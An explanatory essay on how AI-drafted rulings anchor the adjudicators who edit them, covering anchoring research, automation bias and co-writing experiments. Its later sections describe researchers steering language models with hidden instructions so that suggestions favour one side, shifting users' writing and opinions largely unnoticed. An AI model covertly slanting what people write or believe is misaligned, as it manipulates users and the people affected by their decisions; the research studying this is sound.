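# How AI-Written Drafts Influence the People Who Edit Them, and What This Means for Draft Rulings

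## What it means to be anchored on a draft

Some courts and benefit agencies have begun to use language models, programs that generate text from instructions and documents, to draft written rulings in individual cases. A draft ruling contains facts, reasons and a proposed outcome. An adjudicator (an official who decides individual cases under law, such as a judge, an appeals referee or a benefits decision-maker) then revises the draft and signs it. The signature is a safeguard only if the adjudicator can still reach a different conclusion from the draft's. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how a starting point influences later judgments, and researchers have more recently run experiments on people who edit text from language models.

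In an invented case, a warehouse worker lost his job after he missed a shift, and the state agency denied him unemployment benefits for misconduct. At his appeal hearing, the employer produced an attendance log and a written warning. The worker testified that he had texted his supervisor two hours before the shift, and he showed the message on his phone. The next morning the referee, the official who hears such appeals, opens the file and finds a finished draft. It mentions the warning and the missed shift, includes a finding that the worker "gave no proper notice", and upholds the denial. Her job is to revise the draft and sign it.

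### What an editor can take over

These rulings have a fairly standard structure. According to the Kentucky Career Center's web page *The Decision*, claimants receive the facts, the reasons and the decision itself. The North Carolina Division of Employment Security's blank form also has a memorandum of the applicable law between the facts and the reasons. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring UI Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011), which reviewers use to score samples of these decisions, also lists a statement of the issue and a notice of further appeal rights. The part that matters most to the worker is the disposition, the outcome the ruling orders, such as claim allowed or claim denied.

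Facts and conclusions are easy to confuse. In its guidance to agencies on investigating claims, the U.S. Department of Labor treats a worker's destruction of the machine he was using as a fact, and his discharge for misconduct as a conclusion. The draft lists "gave no proper notice" as a fact, but the phrase includes a legal judgment that a text message does not count as proper notice.

An editor can adopt a draft's wording, framing, omissions and conclusion. Wording usually matters least, though "failed to report for work" leaves a different impression from "did not work that day".

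Framing is the choice of which question to treat as central and which facts to put first. One example from the U.S. Department of Labor is a rule that counts absence without proper notice as misconduct if the employee has already been warned about attendance. A draft applying this rule can focus on the warning or on the notice. If it states the issue as "whether the claimant was absent after a warning", which leaves out notice, the worker has more or less lost by the end of the first paragraph. The department also wants the statement of the issue to "establish the boundaries of the decision", so a referee who keeps the draft's wording accepts a limit on what the rest of the decision will consider.

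An omission is a relevant fact, argument or rule that the draft leaves out, such as the text message in this case. It can remain after the referee edits the draft. According to the department's handbook, a referee's findings are final in most states if sufficient evidence supports them. A body that hears a further appeal may therefore work from findings that leave out the message.

These four don't always occur together. The referee could rewrite every sentence and keep the denial. She could also keep nearly all of the text, add one finding about the message, and change "affirmed" to "reversed".

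### Anchoring and how to measure it

Anchoring is the influence of a starting point on a later judgment, beyond what the information in that starting point justifies. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used the term for a pattern in numerical estimates, in which people start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Participants who saw a 10 gave a median estimate of 25 per cent, and those who saw a 65 gave a median of 45. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap. The number on the wheel contained no information about the United Nations, so the whole gap counts as anchoring.

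People can anchor on a starting point they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. A referee who works without a draft also has an anchor, perhaps whichever exhibit is on top of the file.

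Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned the effect into a quantity, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median answer with the high anchor − median answer with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose two groups of judges read the same criminal file, one with a proposed sentence of 10 months and the other with 40, and their median sentences are 18 and 27 months. The answers differ by 9 months and the anchors by 30, so the index is 9/30, or 0.30. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. The index for the wheel of fortune is 20/55, or about 0.36.

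Jacowitz and Kahneman also asked a calibration group for estimates without any anchor, and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. For the length of the Mississippi River, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, figures that *What have I just done?*, a later article on anchoring, also reports. The calibration group makes it possible to measure the effect of each anchor separately, which the index does not. In the invented example, if judges who saw no proposal had a median sentence of 20 months, the low anchor lowered sentences by only 2 months and the high anchor raised them by 7.

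The index needs numbers, but an unemployment ruling is mostly a yes-or-no decision, so findings about the length of criminal sentences may not apply to it. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that anchors had large effects on doctors' judgments of risk, but doctors given low and high anchors did not differ in the treatments they chose. This is not strong evidence that adjudicators are safe from anchoring, because the doctors' anchors were irrelevant numbers, while a draft ruling proposes a decision and argues for it.

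### Automation bias and good reasons

If the referee signs the denial, it may be because she found the draft fluent and never opened the exhibits. That would be automation bias, which means following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, reports that this bias occurs in experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The review separates errors of omission from errors of commission. The referee would make an error of omission if she missed the text message because nothing in the draft pointed to it, and an error of commission if she signed a finding that the file contradicts.

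She may instead have read every exhibit, thought hard about the message, and still found the denial somewhat more plausible than she would have without a draft. This is anchoring, and a human clerk's draft could cause it too.

Or the draft may have pointed her to a page of the employer's rules, already in the file, that requires a telephone call to the shift office. She had overlooked the page, and when she checks it, she finds that it settles the case under the state's law. She has changed her mind for a good reason, and a draft that never had this effect would be of little use.

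Researchers use these terms more loosely. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) describe automation bias as excessive compliance when the system is wrong. That is better called overreliance, since a person can skip her own check and still reach the right answer by luck. They also suggest that a recommendation that arrives first may act as an anchor and cause this compliance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) say that automation bias does the most damage when people accept a wrong recommendation on a task they would have got right alone. Identifying these cases requires knowing a person's unaided judgment, the conclusion she would have reached without any machine output, which the signed ruling does not show.

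Experimenters can distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing at a time, such as presenting the same draft as a clerk's work, or by logging which exhibits people open. They can also make the starting point visibly arbitrary. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), the last digit of each participant's phone number determined one feature of the task, so participants could see that it carried no information. The nearest equivalent for a draft ruling is to tell adjudicators that a coin toss chose the conclusion. But the draft's arguments would still carry information, so this can't separate the explanations as cleanly as a random number can.

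### The draft effect

The draft effect is the difference in outcomes between editors who receive the same file but drafts with opposite conclusions. In an invented example, an experimenter gives 200 adjudicators the same unemployment file, along with a draft they may change however they like. A random 100 get a draft that allows the claim, and the other 100 get one that denies it. In the first group, 62 adjudicators allow the claim, compared with 41 in the second, so the draft effect is 21 percentage points.

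If no adjudicator reacts against a draft by doing the opposite, these results imply that about 41 in every 100 would allow the claim and 38 would deny it whichever draft they got, while 21 would follow the draft. If some do react against drafts, the share who follow must be larger than 21, because their effects and those of the followers partly cancel out. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 21-point difference runs from roughly 7 to 35 points.

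We can measure the draft effect without knowing the right disposition. Everyone had the same file, so a gap of 21 points must come from the drafts or from chance. This is useful because the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically hard to measure, while a prediction of reoffending has a fairly clear benchmark, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions.

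The 21 points are not necessarily all anchoring. Some adjudicators will have found a good argument in the draft, and others will have skipped the file. The draft effect is the total of these influences. It does not measure harm, because a draft can also influence people towards the right answer. Worledge and colleagues tested an assistant that checks legal requirements in debt cases where the defendant has usually not responded. Of their 66 law students, those given the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those who worked without it.

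The harm from a given draft effect depends on how often drafts are wrong. If 5% of drafts proposed the wrong disposition and 21% of adjudicators signed whatever they received, about 1% of rulings would be wrong because of the draft. This estimate is rough because it treats every file as equally open to dispute, but it shows why the draft effect and the drafting tool's error rate are separate questions.

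### Why few edits prove little

Agencies that use drafting tools can easily count how often adjudicators change the text. A low count does not by itself show undue influence, because adjudicators also leave a draft alone when they agree with it. Suppose two agencies have identical records, with adjudicators keeping the proposed disposition in 950 of 1,000 cases. At the first agency, they would have reached the same 950 outcomes without a draft. At the second, they would have reached only 800 of them, so the drafts changed the outcome in 150 cases.

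The real figures are ambiguous in the same way. Agudo and colleagues cite a count in which officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. They also cite a finding that only about two in ten of the prisoners the system rates as high risk reoffend. Together, these figures probably justify some suspicion that the officials are anchored on the system's ratings. But the second figure covers only the high-risk ratings, and neither shows what the officials would have concluded without the system.

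Editors can also leave text unchanged for reasons that have little to do with deference. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers were told to edit a machine-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion, and their edits were "much rarer and smaller than we had anticipated". The model had worked from the writers' own input, so some paragraphs may already have been close to their opinions. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who edited abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones, and how readable they found the text seems to explain part of their editing.

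Heavy editing does not prove independence, since an adjudicator can polish every paragraph of a ruling without ever questioning its outcome. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who write audio descriptions of video, therefore examines the types of edits as well as their number. In draft rulings, the most important edits are those that change the disposition, followed by those that restore facts the draft left out.

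To show that a draft moved its editors, a study needs to compare them with a group that decides the same file with no draft or with the opposite draft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about algorithmic recommendations, whose impact researchers can estimate only by comparing aided decisions with those of people who decide alone. The study should assign participants to groups at random, because an office that sends drafts only in simple cases will see high agreement due to the simplicity of the cases. Comparing opposite drafts gives a bigger difference and so requires fewer participants, while a no-draft group shows how much each draft moved decisions. If 55 of another 100 adjudicators in the invented experiment allowed the claim without a draft, the allowing draft added 7 percentage points and the denying draft took away 14.

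A researcher can also ask each adjudicator for an unaided judgment before showing the draft, and then see who changes sides, which a comparison of groups cannot show. But people who have just written down an answer may hold on to it. In systems like RisCanvi, as Agudo and colleagues describe them, the official sees the machine's assessment first and only confirms or modifies it, so an experiment that begins with the official's own answer may understate how much a draft influences officials in practice.

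## Why a draft might move the person who edits it

At least seven processes could make a referee more likely to deny the warehouse worker's claim after reading a draft that denies it. Telling them apart is useful because a measure that weakens one may not affect the others. For example, an agency that gives its referees more time per file assumes that they follow drafts because they are rushed.

### Adjusting too little

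Tversky and Kahneman described how people adjust too little from a starting value. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, attributed this to people stopping once they reach a plausible value. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, set out the steps. Someone who has just considered whether the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles picks a direction and keeps adjusting until she reaches a figure that seems reasonable. Many figures seem reasonable to most people, so she tends to stop fairly close to 1,200. A referee editing a draft might similarly soften a harsh finding and stop when the ruling looks acceptable, before she has seriously considered allowing the claim.

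If this is right, people who try harder should end up further from the anchor. But paying people for accuracy had rarely had that effect when the experimenter supplied the number. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust only from some anchors, such as numbers they think of themselves and know to be close but wrong, and not from uncertain numbers that someone else provides. A referee doesn't write the draft herself, and it may well be correct, so by this reasoning she would not adjust from it, and her agreement with it would need another explanation.

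Simmons and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which way to move. Suppose someone sees the figure 500,000, guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs, and then learns that a closer estimate will earn her money. She doesn't know whether 520,000 is too high or too low, so she may move back towards 500,000. In one of their experiments, 225 people started from normal human body temperature and estimated either the highest temperature ever recorded in a human or the average temperature of a bobcat. They then revised their estimates for money. On average, people estimating the human record, who knew it had to be higher than the starting point, moved 0.24 standard deviations further from it, while people estimating the bobcat's temperature moved 0.21 standard deviations back towards it.

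For draft rulings, this suggests that extra care helps mainly when the referee already knows that the draft is wrong. In a close case, it could even lead her back to the draft's version. She might write a finding that the text message was proper notice, worry that she has gone too far, and delete it.

Another way to test the adjustment explanation is to limit people's time. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) wrote adjustment as a formula in which a person moves by a fixed amount at each step until she runs out of steps or time. The formula implies that people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. In four studies with 898 participants in total, the researchers found almost no relation between time pressure and anchoring (r = 0.02, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.09). They reject the current version of the model and suggest that people may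 move back and forth. But their time limits ranged from one second for an item to two minutes for a whole set, and only two of the four studies showed clear anchoring. We can therefore learn little from these results about a referee who gets an hour for a file instead of ten minutes.

People may also avoid changes that feel extreme. In one study in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, participants adjusted less from the anchor if they had first considered whether the outcome would fall within a smaller distance of it, rather than a larger one. When a ruling has only two possible outcomes, changing the draft's outcome means reversing it. If extremeness matters, referees are likely to depart from drafts more often when the law allows an outcome in between, such as a shorter disqualification from benefits.

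### Looking for what supports the draft

Mussweiler and Strack (1999), in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm*, proposed selective accessibility, a process that involves no adjustment. People test whether the anchor is the right answer, and this brings supporting information to mind. *Anchoring Revisited*, a review of the rival explanations, gives the example of asking whether the annual mean temperature in Germany is higher or lower than 20°C. Someone who tests whether it is 20°C might think of warm summer days, which raises her estimate. A referee who reads that the worker "gave no proper notice" would test that claim, and would think of the attendance log more easily than the message on the worker's phone.

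If this explanation is right, thinking harder is not enough, because the referee may just find more reasons to support the draft. Asking her why the draft might be wrong should help. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer report that listing arguments against an anchor reduced its effect on experts. That result doesn't settle whether the explanation is right, though, because reasons against a draft are also new information, and listing them takes effort that a hurried editor would have skipped.

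Direct tests have not supported selective accessibility. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for it in four experiments with a test that researchers had used to detect it, or in a fifth with another method, although anchoring itself was robust. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, a preprint, bases the conclusion in its title on a task in which people compared a category with an anchor and then named an example from the category.

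These tests were about what an anchor brings to mind, but a referee also has a file, which she can search selectively. If referees do this, the logs should record those with a draft that denies the claim opening the employer's exhibits first and being more likely to stop there. Selective searching could therefore affect draft rulings even if it poorly explains how people estimate river lengths.

### Saving effort, learning something and trusting the source

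A referee with too many files may accept a draft because writing her own ruling would take longer. The effect should then grow with her caseload, and shrink if she has to read the exhibits anyway. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, with suggestions from a model set up to favour one side. The fastest writers leaned furthest towards the model's side, which fits this explanation. But the writers chose their own pace, so the fast ones may have cared less about the topic.

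If the referee changes her mind because the draft contains a good argument she had missed, the same argument should move her about as much in a separate memo with no proposed outcome, and a draft with weaker arguments should move her less. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information fully explains their results, partly because they would expect arguments to persuade people gradually, but their participants' posts leaned towards the model's view from the first sentence. This is not a strong objection, since the first suggestion may already have contained the persuasive point.

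Even a draft without arguments can seem informative. One explanation for anchoring in *Anchoring Revisited* is that participants expect an experimenter to be cooperative and to mention only plausible numbers. A referee may likewise assume that her agency would not send her an absurd draft. Telling her that the conclusion was chosen by coin toss should remove this part of the draft's influence.

Deference means going along with a source because it seems expert. An experimenter could test for it by giving every referee the same text and telling half that an experienced colleague wrote it and the other half that a trainee did. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people classify images with help from a fictitious AI system that made systematic errors. In two experiments, participants who copied more of its errors also rated it as more accurate (r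 = 0.56 and 0.61). In a third, the correlation was close to zero. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have trusted the system because they had followed it.

### Inferring a view from one's own text, and missing what is absent

People sometimes work out what they think from what they have done. Jakesch and colleagues use this idea, called self-perception theory, to suggest that writers who accept a model's sentences may come to hold the opinion in them, especially if they had no firm view before. A referee who has spent forty minutes polishing the reasons for a denial may conclude that she finds them convincing. To test this, an experimenter could have some referees edit a draft and others only read it, and then ask all of them for their own view of the case. If self-perception is at work, the editors' views should shift further toward the draft, and the shift should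 outlast the task. Someone who follows a draft to save effort, by contrast, has no particular reason to believe it afterwards.

The last process is neglect of what the draft leaves out. Tversky and Kahneman found that people were very confident that a man was a librarian when a description of him fitted the stereotype, even if the description was "scanty, unreliable, or outdated". Their confidence came from the fit, and they took little account of how much was missing. A draft that leaves out the text message seems more coherent than one that discusses it. A draft that mentions the message and gives a reason for rejecting it should move referees less than one that never mentions it if they neglect omissions, and more if they respond to arguments.

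### What four changes would do to the draft effect

The table shows how each explanation predicts the draft effect would change if an agency changed one part of its procedure. Most entries are inferences, since these explanations were mostly developed for tasks other than draft rulings.

| Explanation | More time | General warning that drafts can be wrong | Referee states her own view first | Weaker arguments in the draft |
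|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Smaller, if she knows which way to move | About the same | Smaller | About the same |
| Selective accessibility | About the same | About the same | Smaller | About the same |
| Saving effort | Smaller | Smaller, if she then checks the file | Smaller | About the same |
| Information | The same or larger | About the same | About the same | Smaller |
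| Deference | About the same | Smaller | Slightly smaller | About the same, unless the errors are obvious |
| Self-perception | About the same | About the same | Smaller | About the same, if she keeps the text |
| Neglect of omissions | Smaller, if she spends it on the file | About the same | Smaller, if she has read the file | About the same |

Having editors state their own view before they read the draft may be a good remedy, because it should help under most of the explanations. For the same reason, testing it would reveal little about why drafts influence editors. Weakening the draft's arguments would be a more informative test, since only the information explanation clearly predicts that the draft would then have less influence.

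Warnings seem to do little to stop people from anchoring on numbers. According to *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, anchoring occurs even when experimenters tell participants to disregard the anchor. A replication of one of Epley and Gilovich's studies also found evidence that a forewarning doesn't change how far people adjust from an anchor. Neither result rules out that a warning would reduce deference, because few people defer to a random number as they would to an expert.

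Several processes can operate at once. Simmons and colleagues argue that adjustment and selective accessibility both contribute to anchoring, and a referee could easily be tired, impressed by the draft and persuaded by one of its arguments. Experiments are therefore more likely to show how much each process contributes than to find a single cause.

### The case for deferring

Whether a referee should follow drafts depends on how often the drafts are right. Suppose an agency has 1,000 files, each with one correct disposition. The drafts propose the correct one in 90% of the files, and a referee working alone reaches it in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the referee working alone is right 80% of the time whether the draft is right or wrong.

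The drafts are right in 900 of 1,000 files. Working alone, the referee reaches the same ruling in 720 of these and a wrong one in 180. In the 100 files where the draft is wrong, she is right in 80 and makes the same mistake in 20. She and the draft therefore disagree in 260 files, and the draft is right in 180 of them, or 69%. If all she knows is that they disagree, she should go with the draft. Doing so every time raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%.

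But deferring also removes the check on the drafts. On her own, she would have caught 80 of the 100 wrong ones. If she always defers, she catches none, and the agency would get the same 1,000 outcomes without her.

She can beat both policies if she has some sense of when to trust her own view. Suppose she keeps it in 60 of the 80 files where she is right and the draft is wrong, and also in 40 of the 180 where the draft is right and she is wrong. She then gets 900 + 60 − 40 = 920 files right. To do better than always deferring, she has to be right in more than half of the files where she overrides the draft. Since she is right in only 31% of her disagreements with the draft, she needs a specific reason to override it, such as testimony that it does not address.

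The 90% is also only an average. Suppose that in 100 of these files the outcome depends on live testimony, and the drafts are right in only 50 of them, while she is still right in 80. She and the draft would disagree in 50, and she would be right in 40 of those. Always deferring would be a bad rule for these 100 files, although it works well for the 1,000 as a whole.

### Justified reliance and overreliance

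An adjudicator is justified in relying on a draft when she has good reason to think it is more likely to be right than her own judgment on the point in question. Justified reliance is still overreliance if the draft she accepted was wrong, because justification depends on what she knew at the time. In the 1,000-file example, a referee who knows only the averages and follows a draft that turns out to be wrong has overrelied on it, even though her reliance was reasonable.

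Relying too little is also a mistake. In the example, a referee who ignores the drafts rejects 180 correct ones. This is a realistic worry, because people in advice-taking studies typically discount information from others, as Röseler and colleagues note.

Vicente and Matute's first experiment is a fairly clear case of people relying on a system when they shouldn't. In it, 169 psychology students judged whether images of cells were positive for an invented disease by which of two colours was more common. A fictitious system labelled 50 of the 60 images correctly and got all ten images with one mix of colours wrong. Students without the labels got about 98% of all the images right, compared with the system's 83%, so students had nothing to gain from the labels. Yet those who saw them misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten difficult images, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't. Experience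 with the task did not prevent such errors. In a later experiment, participants misclassified 7% of these images when they first worked alone, and 37% once the labels appeared.

Influence alone therefore doesn't prove harm. If the referee in the 1,000-file example always defers, the drafts change her answer in 260 files and improve it in 180 of them. To show harm, a researcher has to count the changes in each direction and decide how much each kind of error matters. A wrongful denial can leave a worker without rent money, which most people would consider worse than a wrongful payment of the same size. It also matters whom the errors affect. If a drafting tool always mishandled notice by text message, its 100 errors could all affect one group of workers, even though the referee alone would make 200 errors.

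Why a draft influences a referee also affects whether it does more good than harm. Good arguments should persuade her more often than bad ones, so a draft that influences her by informing her should help on balance. But if she accepts drafts to save effort, she will accept right and wrong ones about equally often.

### When the draft and the adjudicator make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is convenient but probably unrealistic. A file with a missing exhibit can mislead both the tool and the referee, and some legal questions are hard for both. Suppose the accuracy rates stay at 90% and 80%, but the referee working alone is right in only 40 of the 100 files where the draft is wrong.

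| Number of files out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 760 |
| Draft right, referee wrong | 180 | 140 |
| Draft wrong, referee right | 80 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |

The referee and the draft now disagree in 180 files, and the draft is right in 140 of them, or 78%. The referee therefore has more reason than before to defer when they disagree, and she loses less by deferring, because she would have caught only 40 wrong drafts instead of 80. Even if she always knew whom to trust, she would get only 940 files right, compared with 980 when the errors were independent.

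Overlapping errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the referee and the draft are right. With independent errors, they agree in 740 files and are both wrong in 20 of those, or 2.7%. With overlapping errors, they agree in 820 and are both wrong in 60, or 7.3%. An agency that saw only the agreement rate might conclude that the process had become more reliable. Tversky and Kahneman described a similar mistake, in which people are more confident in predictions from redundant sources even though independent sources would make the predictions more accurate.

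Drafts can cause some of this overlap. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who began with the faulty system still misclassified 33% of the difficult images after the experimenters switched it off. People who had not yet used it misclassified 7%. If referees learn from drafts in the same way, an agency that measured their accuracy before introducing the tool would overestimate how many wrong drafts they can catch after a year of using it.

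## Co-writing experiments with opinionated language models

Vicente and Matute's participants copied errors about images that had a correct label. Language models can also influence what people write on questions with no correct answer. Most of the evidence comes from co-writing experiments, in which a person types a short text while a model suggests how to continue it. Researchers give these writers an opinionated model, which is set up to favour one side of a question. They compare the finished texts and then ask the writers what they think. An attitude shift is a change in the views people report after they finish writing.

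Unlike a referee who is given a draft ruling, a co-writer starts with an empty page. But comparing co-writers whose models favoured opposite sides follows the same logic as measuring the draft effect.

### How Jakesch and colleagues steered the assistant

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They asked each person to write a reply of at least five sentences to a question about whether social media is good for society, posted on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. 507 participants wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that argued against it.

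The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. About 1.5 seconds after a writer stopped typing, a suggestion appeared letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers steered it by adding text that the writer couldn't see. Before her post, they put the question and an instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for the other group, why it is bad. When a writer argued firmly for the opposite view, the model continued her argument instead. So they added a reminder just before her latest sentence, asking for one sentence that continued the essay and explained why social media is good. If a writer in the favourable group had just typed that her nephew was bullied online, the model would receive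 the question and instruction, her earlier sentences, the reminder, and then the sentence about her nephew. It might well suggest that online friends had helped him through it.

Raters labeled a sample of the suggestions to check the result. Of the full-sentence suggestions, 86% supported the intended side. This fell to 62% when the model was completing a sentence the writer had begun, so the writer's own words limited the steering somewhat.

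### What people wrote

A separate group of 500 people judged whether each sentence in the posts argued that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. People who wrote alone were slightly critical, with 38% of their sentences arguing that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good (95% CI 1.83 to 2.30), and those with the critical one were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad (95% CI 1.79 to 2.24).

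These figures come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than probabilities. Doubling the odds would raise the favourable share of sentences from 28% to about 44%, and the critical share from 38% to about 55%. These increases are smaller than a doubling of the shares, but still large for an assistant that people could ignore.

Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. In most of the remaining sentences, they wrote the beginning and accepted a suggested ending. About one person in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the model.

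To see whether haste explained the results, the researchers compared fast and slow writers, scoring each post from −1, if every sentence was critical, to 1, if every sentence was favourable. On average, an assistant moved posts 0.29 points towards its side. The shift was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Convenience therefore seems to explain some of the influence, although the writers chose their own pace. The slower writers had plenty of time to write five sentences, yet their posts still shifted about half as far as those of the fastest writers.

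People who wrote alone tended to open their posts with two favourable sentences, then turn critical and end on a critical note. People who wrote with an assistant followed much the same pattern, but their posts were more favourable or more critical throughout. A reader would probably not have noticed anything odd about a post written with an assistant.

### What people believed afterwards

After the writing task, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers did not ask this straight away, so that participants would be less likely to guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Among people who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media.

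The researchers also report the shift as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both close to 0.2, which is conventionally a small effect. The effect on the posts was 0.5, which is conventionally medium, although Jakesch and colleagues call it large.

The combined effects of the two opposing assistants left their users about 0.4 standard deviations apart in their opinions and about 1.0 apart in their posts. The model influenced the text more than twice as much as the beliefs, so some people must have submitted arguments that they only partly accepted. For a draft ruling, the effect on the text is probably more relevant, because a ruling takes effect as written, whatever the referee privately thinks.

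Few participants noticed the slant. When the suggestions supported their view, only 10% said they were not balanced and reasonable. When the suggestions opposed their view, 30% said this, but more than half still called them balanced. Most participants also believed that the model had not changed their argument. About 84% of those whose view it supported considered it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those whose view it opposed said that it lacked expertise.

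### The missing measure of prior opinion

A weakness of these comparisons between people who agreed and disagreed with the model is that they rely on participants' memory of their earlier opinions. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought about social media beforehand, because they did not want to commit them to an opinion before the task.

The answers depended partly on which assistant people had used, an effect the researchers estimated at 14% of a standard deviation. A writer might begin with mild doubts about social media, warm to it while using the favourable assistant, and then recall having always liked it. She would be counted as someone who already agreed with the model, and she would probably also have accepted many suggestions. The finding that people accepted more suggestions when they agreed with the model may therefore be partly circular,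 since accepting suggestions could have produced some of the agreement.

The main results do not have this problem, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random and compared whole groups. But the experiment cannot show how many people changed sides or whether people with firm opinions resisted.

The same problem would affect an agency that asked its referees, after they had signed, what they would have decided without the draft. Some of them would have formed no unaided judgment to remember, and the draft might already have influenced the memories of the rest.

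### How suggestions changed the topics

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this influence works as people write. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a similar assistant, playing back a recording of each session so participants could explain what they were thinking at each point. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

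In the interviews, people described starting to think about what to say and then having to read a suggestion. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. They then tended to ask whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than working out their own view, and many suggestions could pass that test. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another because "they weren't wrong". Another reported having "started thinking less about the pros".

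These are small samples of people's own accounts, but the 2023 sessions are consistent with them. The researchers used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. The favourable assistant often brought up global connections, while the critical one often brought up addiction, bullying and loneliness. People's posts leaned towards the topics their assistant raised. Posts written with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than posts by people who wrote alone.

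Within a group, the more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even when the researchers counted only words people typed themselves. Some of this correlation must come from writers influencing the suggestions, since the model was continuing what they had already typed. The differences between the groups are better evidence of the assistants' influence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

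This influence resembles what the first section called framing and omission. People in these experiments were free to raise other topics but wrote less about them. Similarly, a referee may accept a draft's finding about the written warning because it is true, and never ask about the text message.

Editing did not necessarily undo the model's influence. One participant deleted "overall" from a suggestion that social media is, overall, good for society, because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. The edited sentence was more cautious, but it still answered the question the suggestion had raised. Another participant described the edited text as "the same ideas, but just written differently".

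Some of the 19 people resisted the assistant. Three found it a constant intrusion, and one of them, a trained writer, typed quickly to keep suggestions from appearing. Two people, including one of these three, wanted to argue against suggestions they disagreed with. These two kept their own opinions, but the suggestions still set the topic.

Participants mostly felt in control because they could change the text at any time. One, who had also noticed drifting from a neutral position, said, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." A referee can likewise reverse a draft ruling, but she will do so only if something makes her disagree with it.

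### Two experiments on political questions

One experiment on one mild topic is limited evidence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two larger experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Participants' attitudes moved towards the model's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence.

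*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), a news article based partly on an interview with Sterling Williams-Ceci, describes the experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second had a GPT-3.5 assistant that favoured standardised tests and suggested phrases of about 24 words. A third had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

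According to Dolan, people who used the assistant finished nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. For example, the average would move that far if almost half the group moved by one point and everyone else stayed put. Answers on such scales often have a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points. If these did too, the shift would be roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is larger than in the 2023 experiment.

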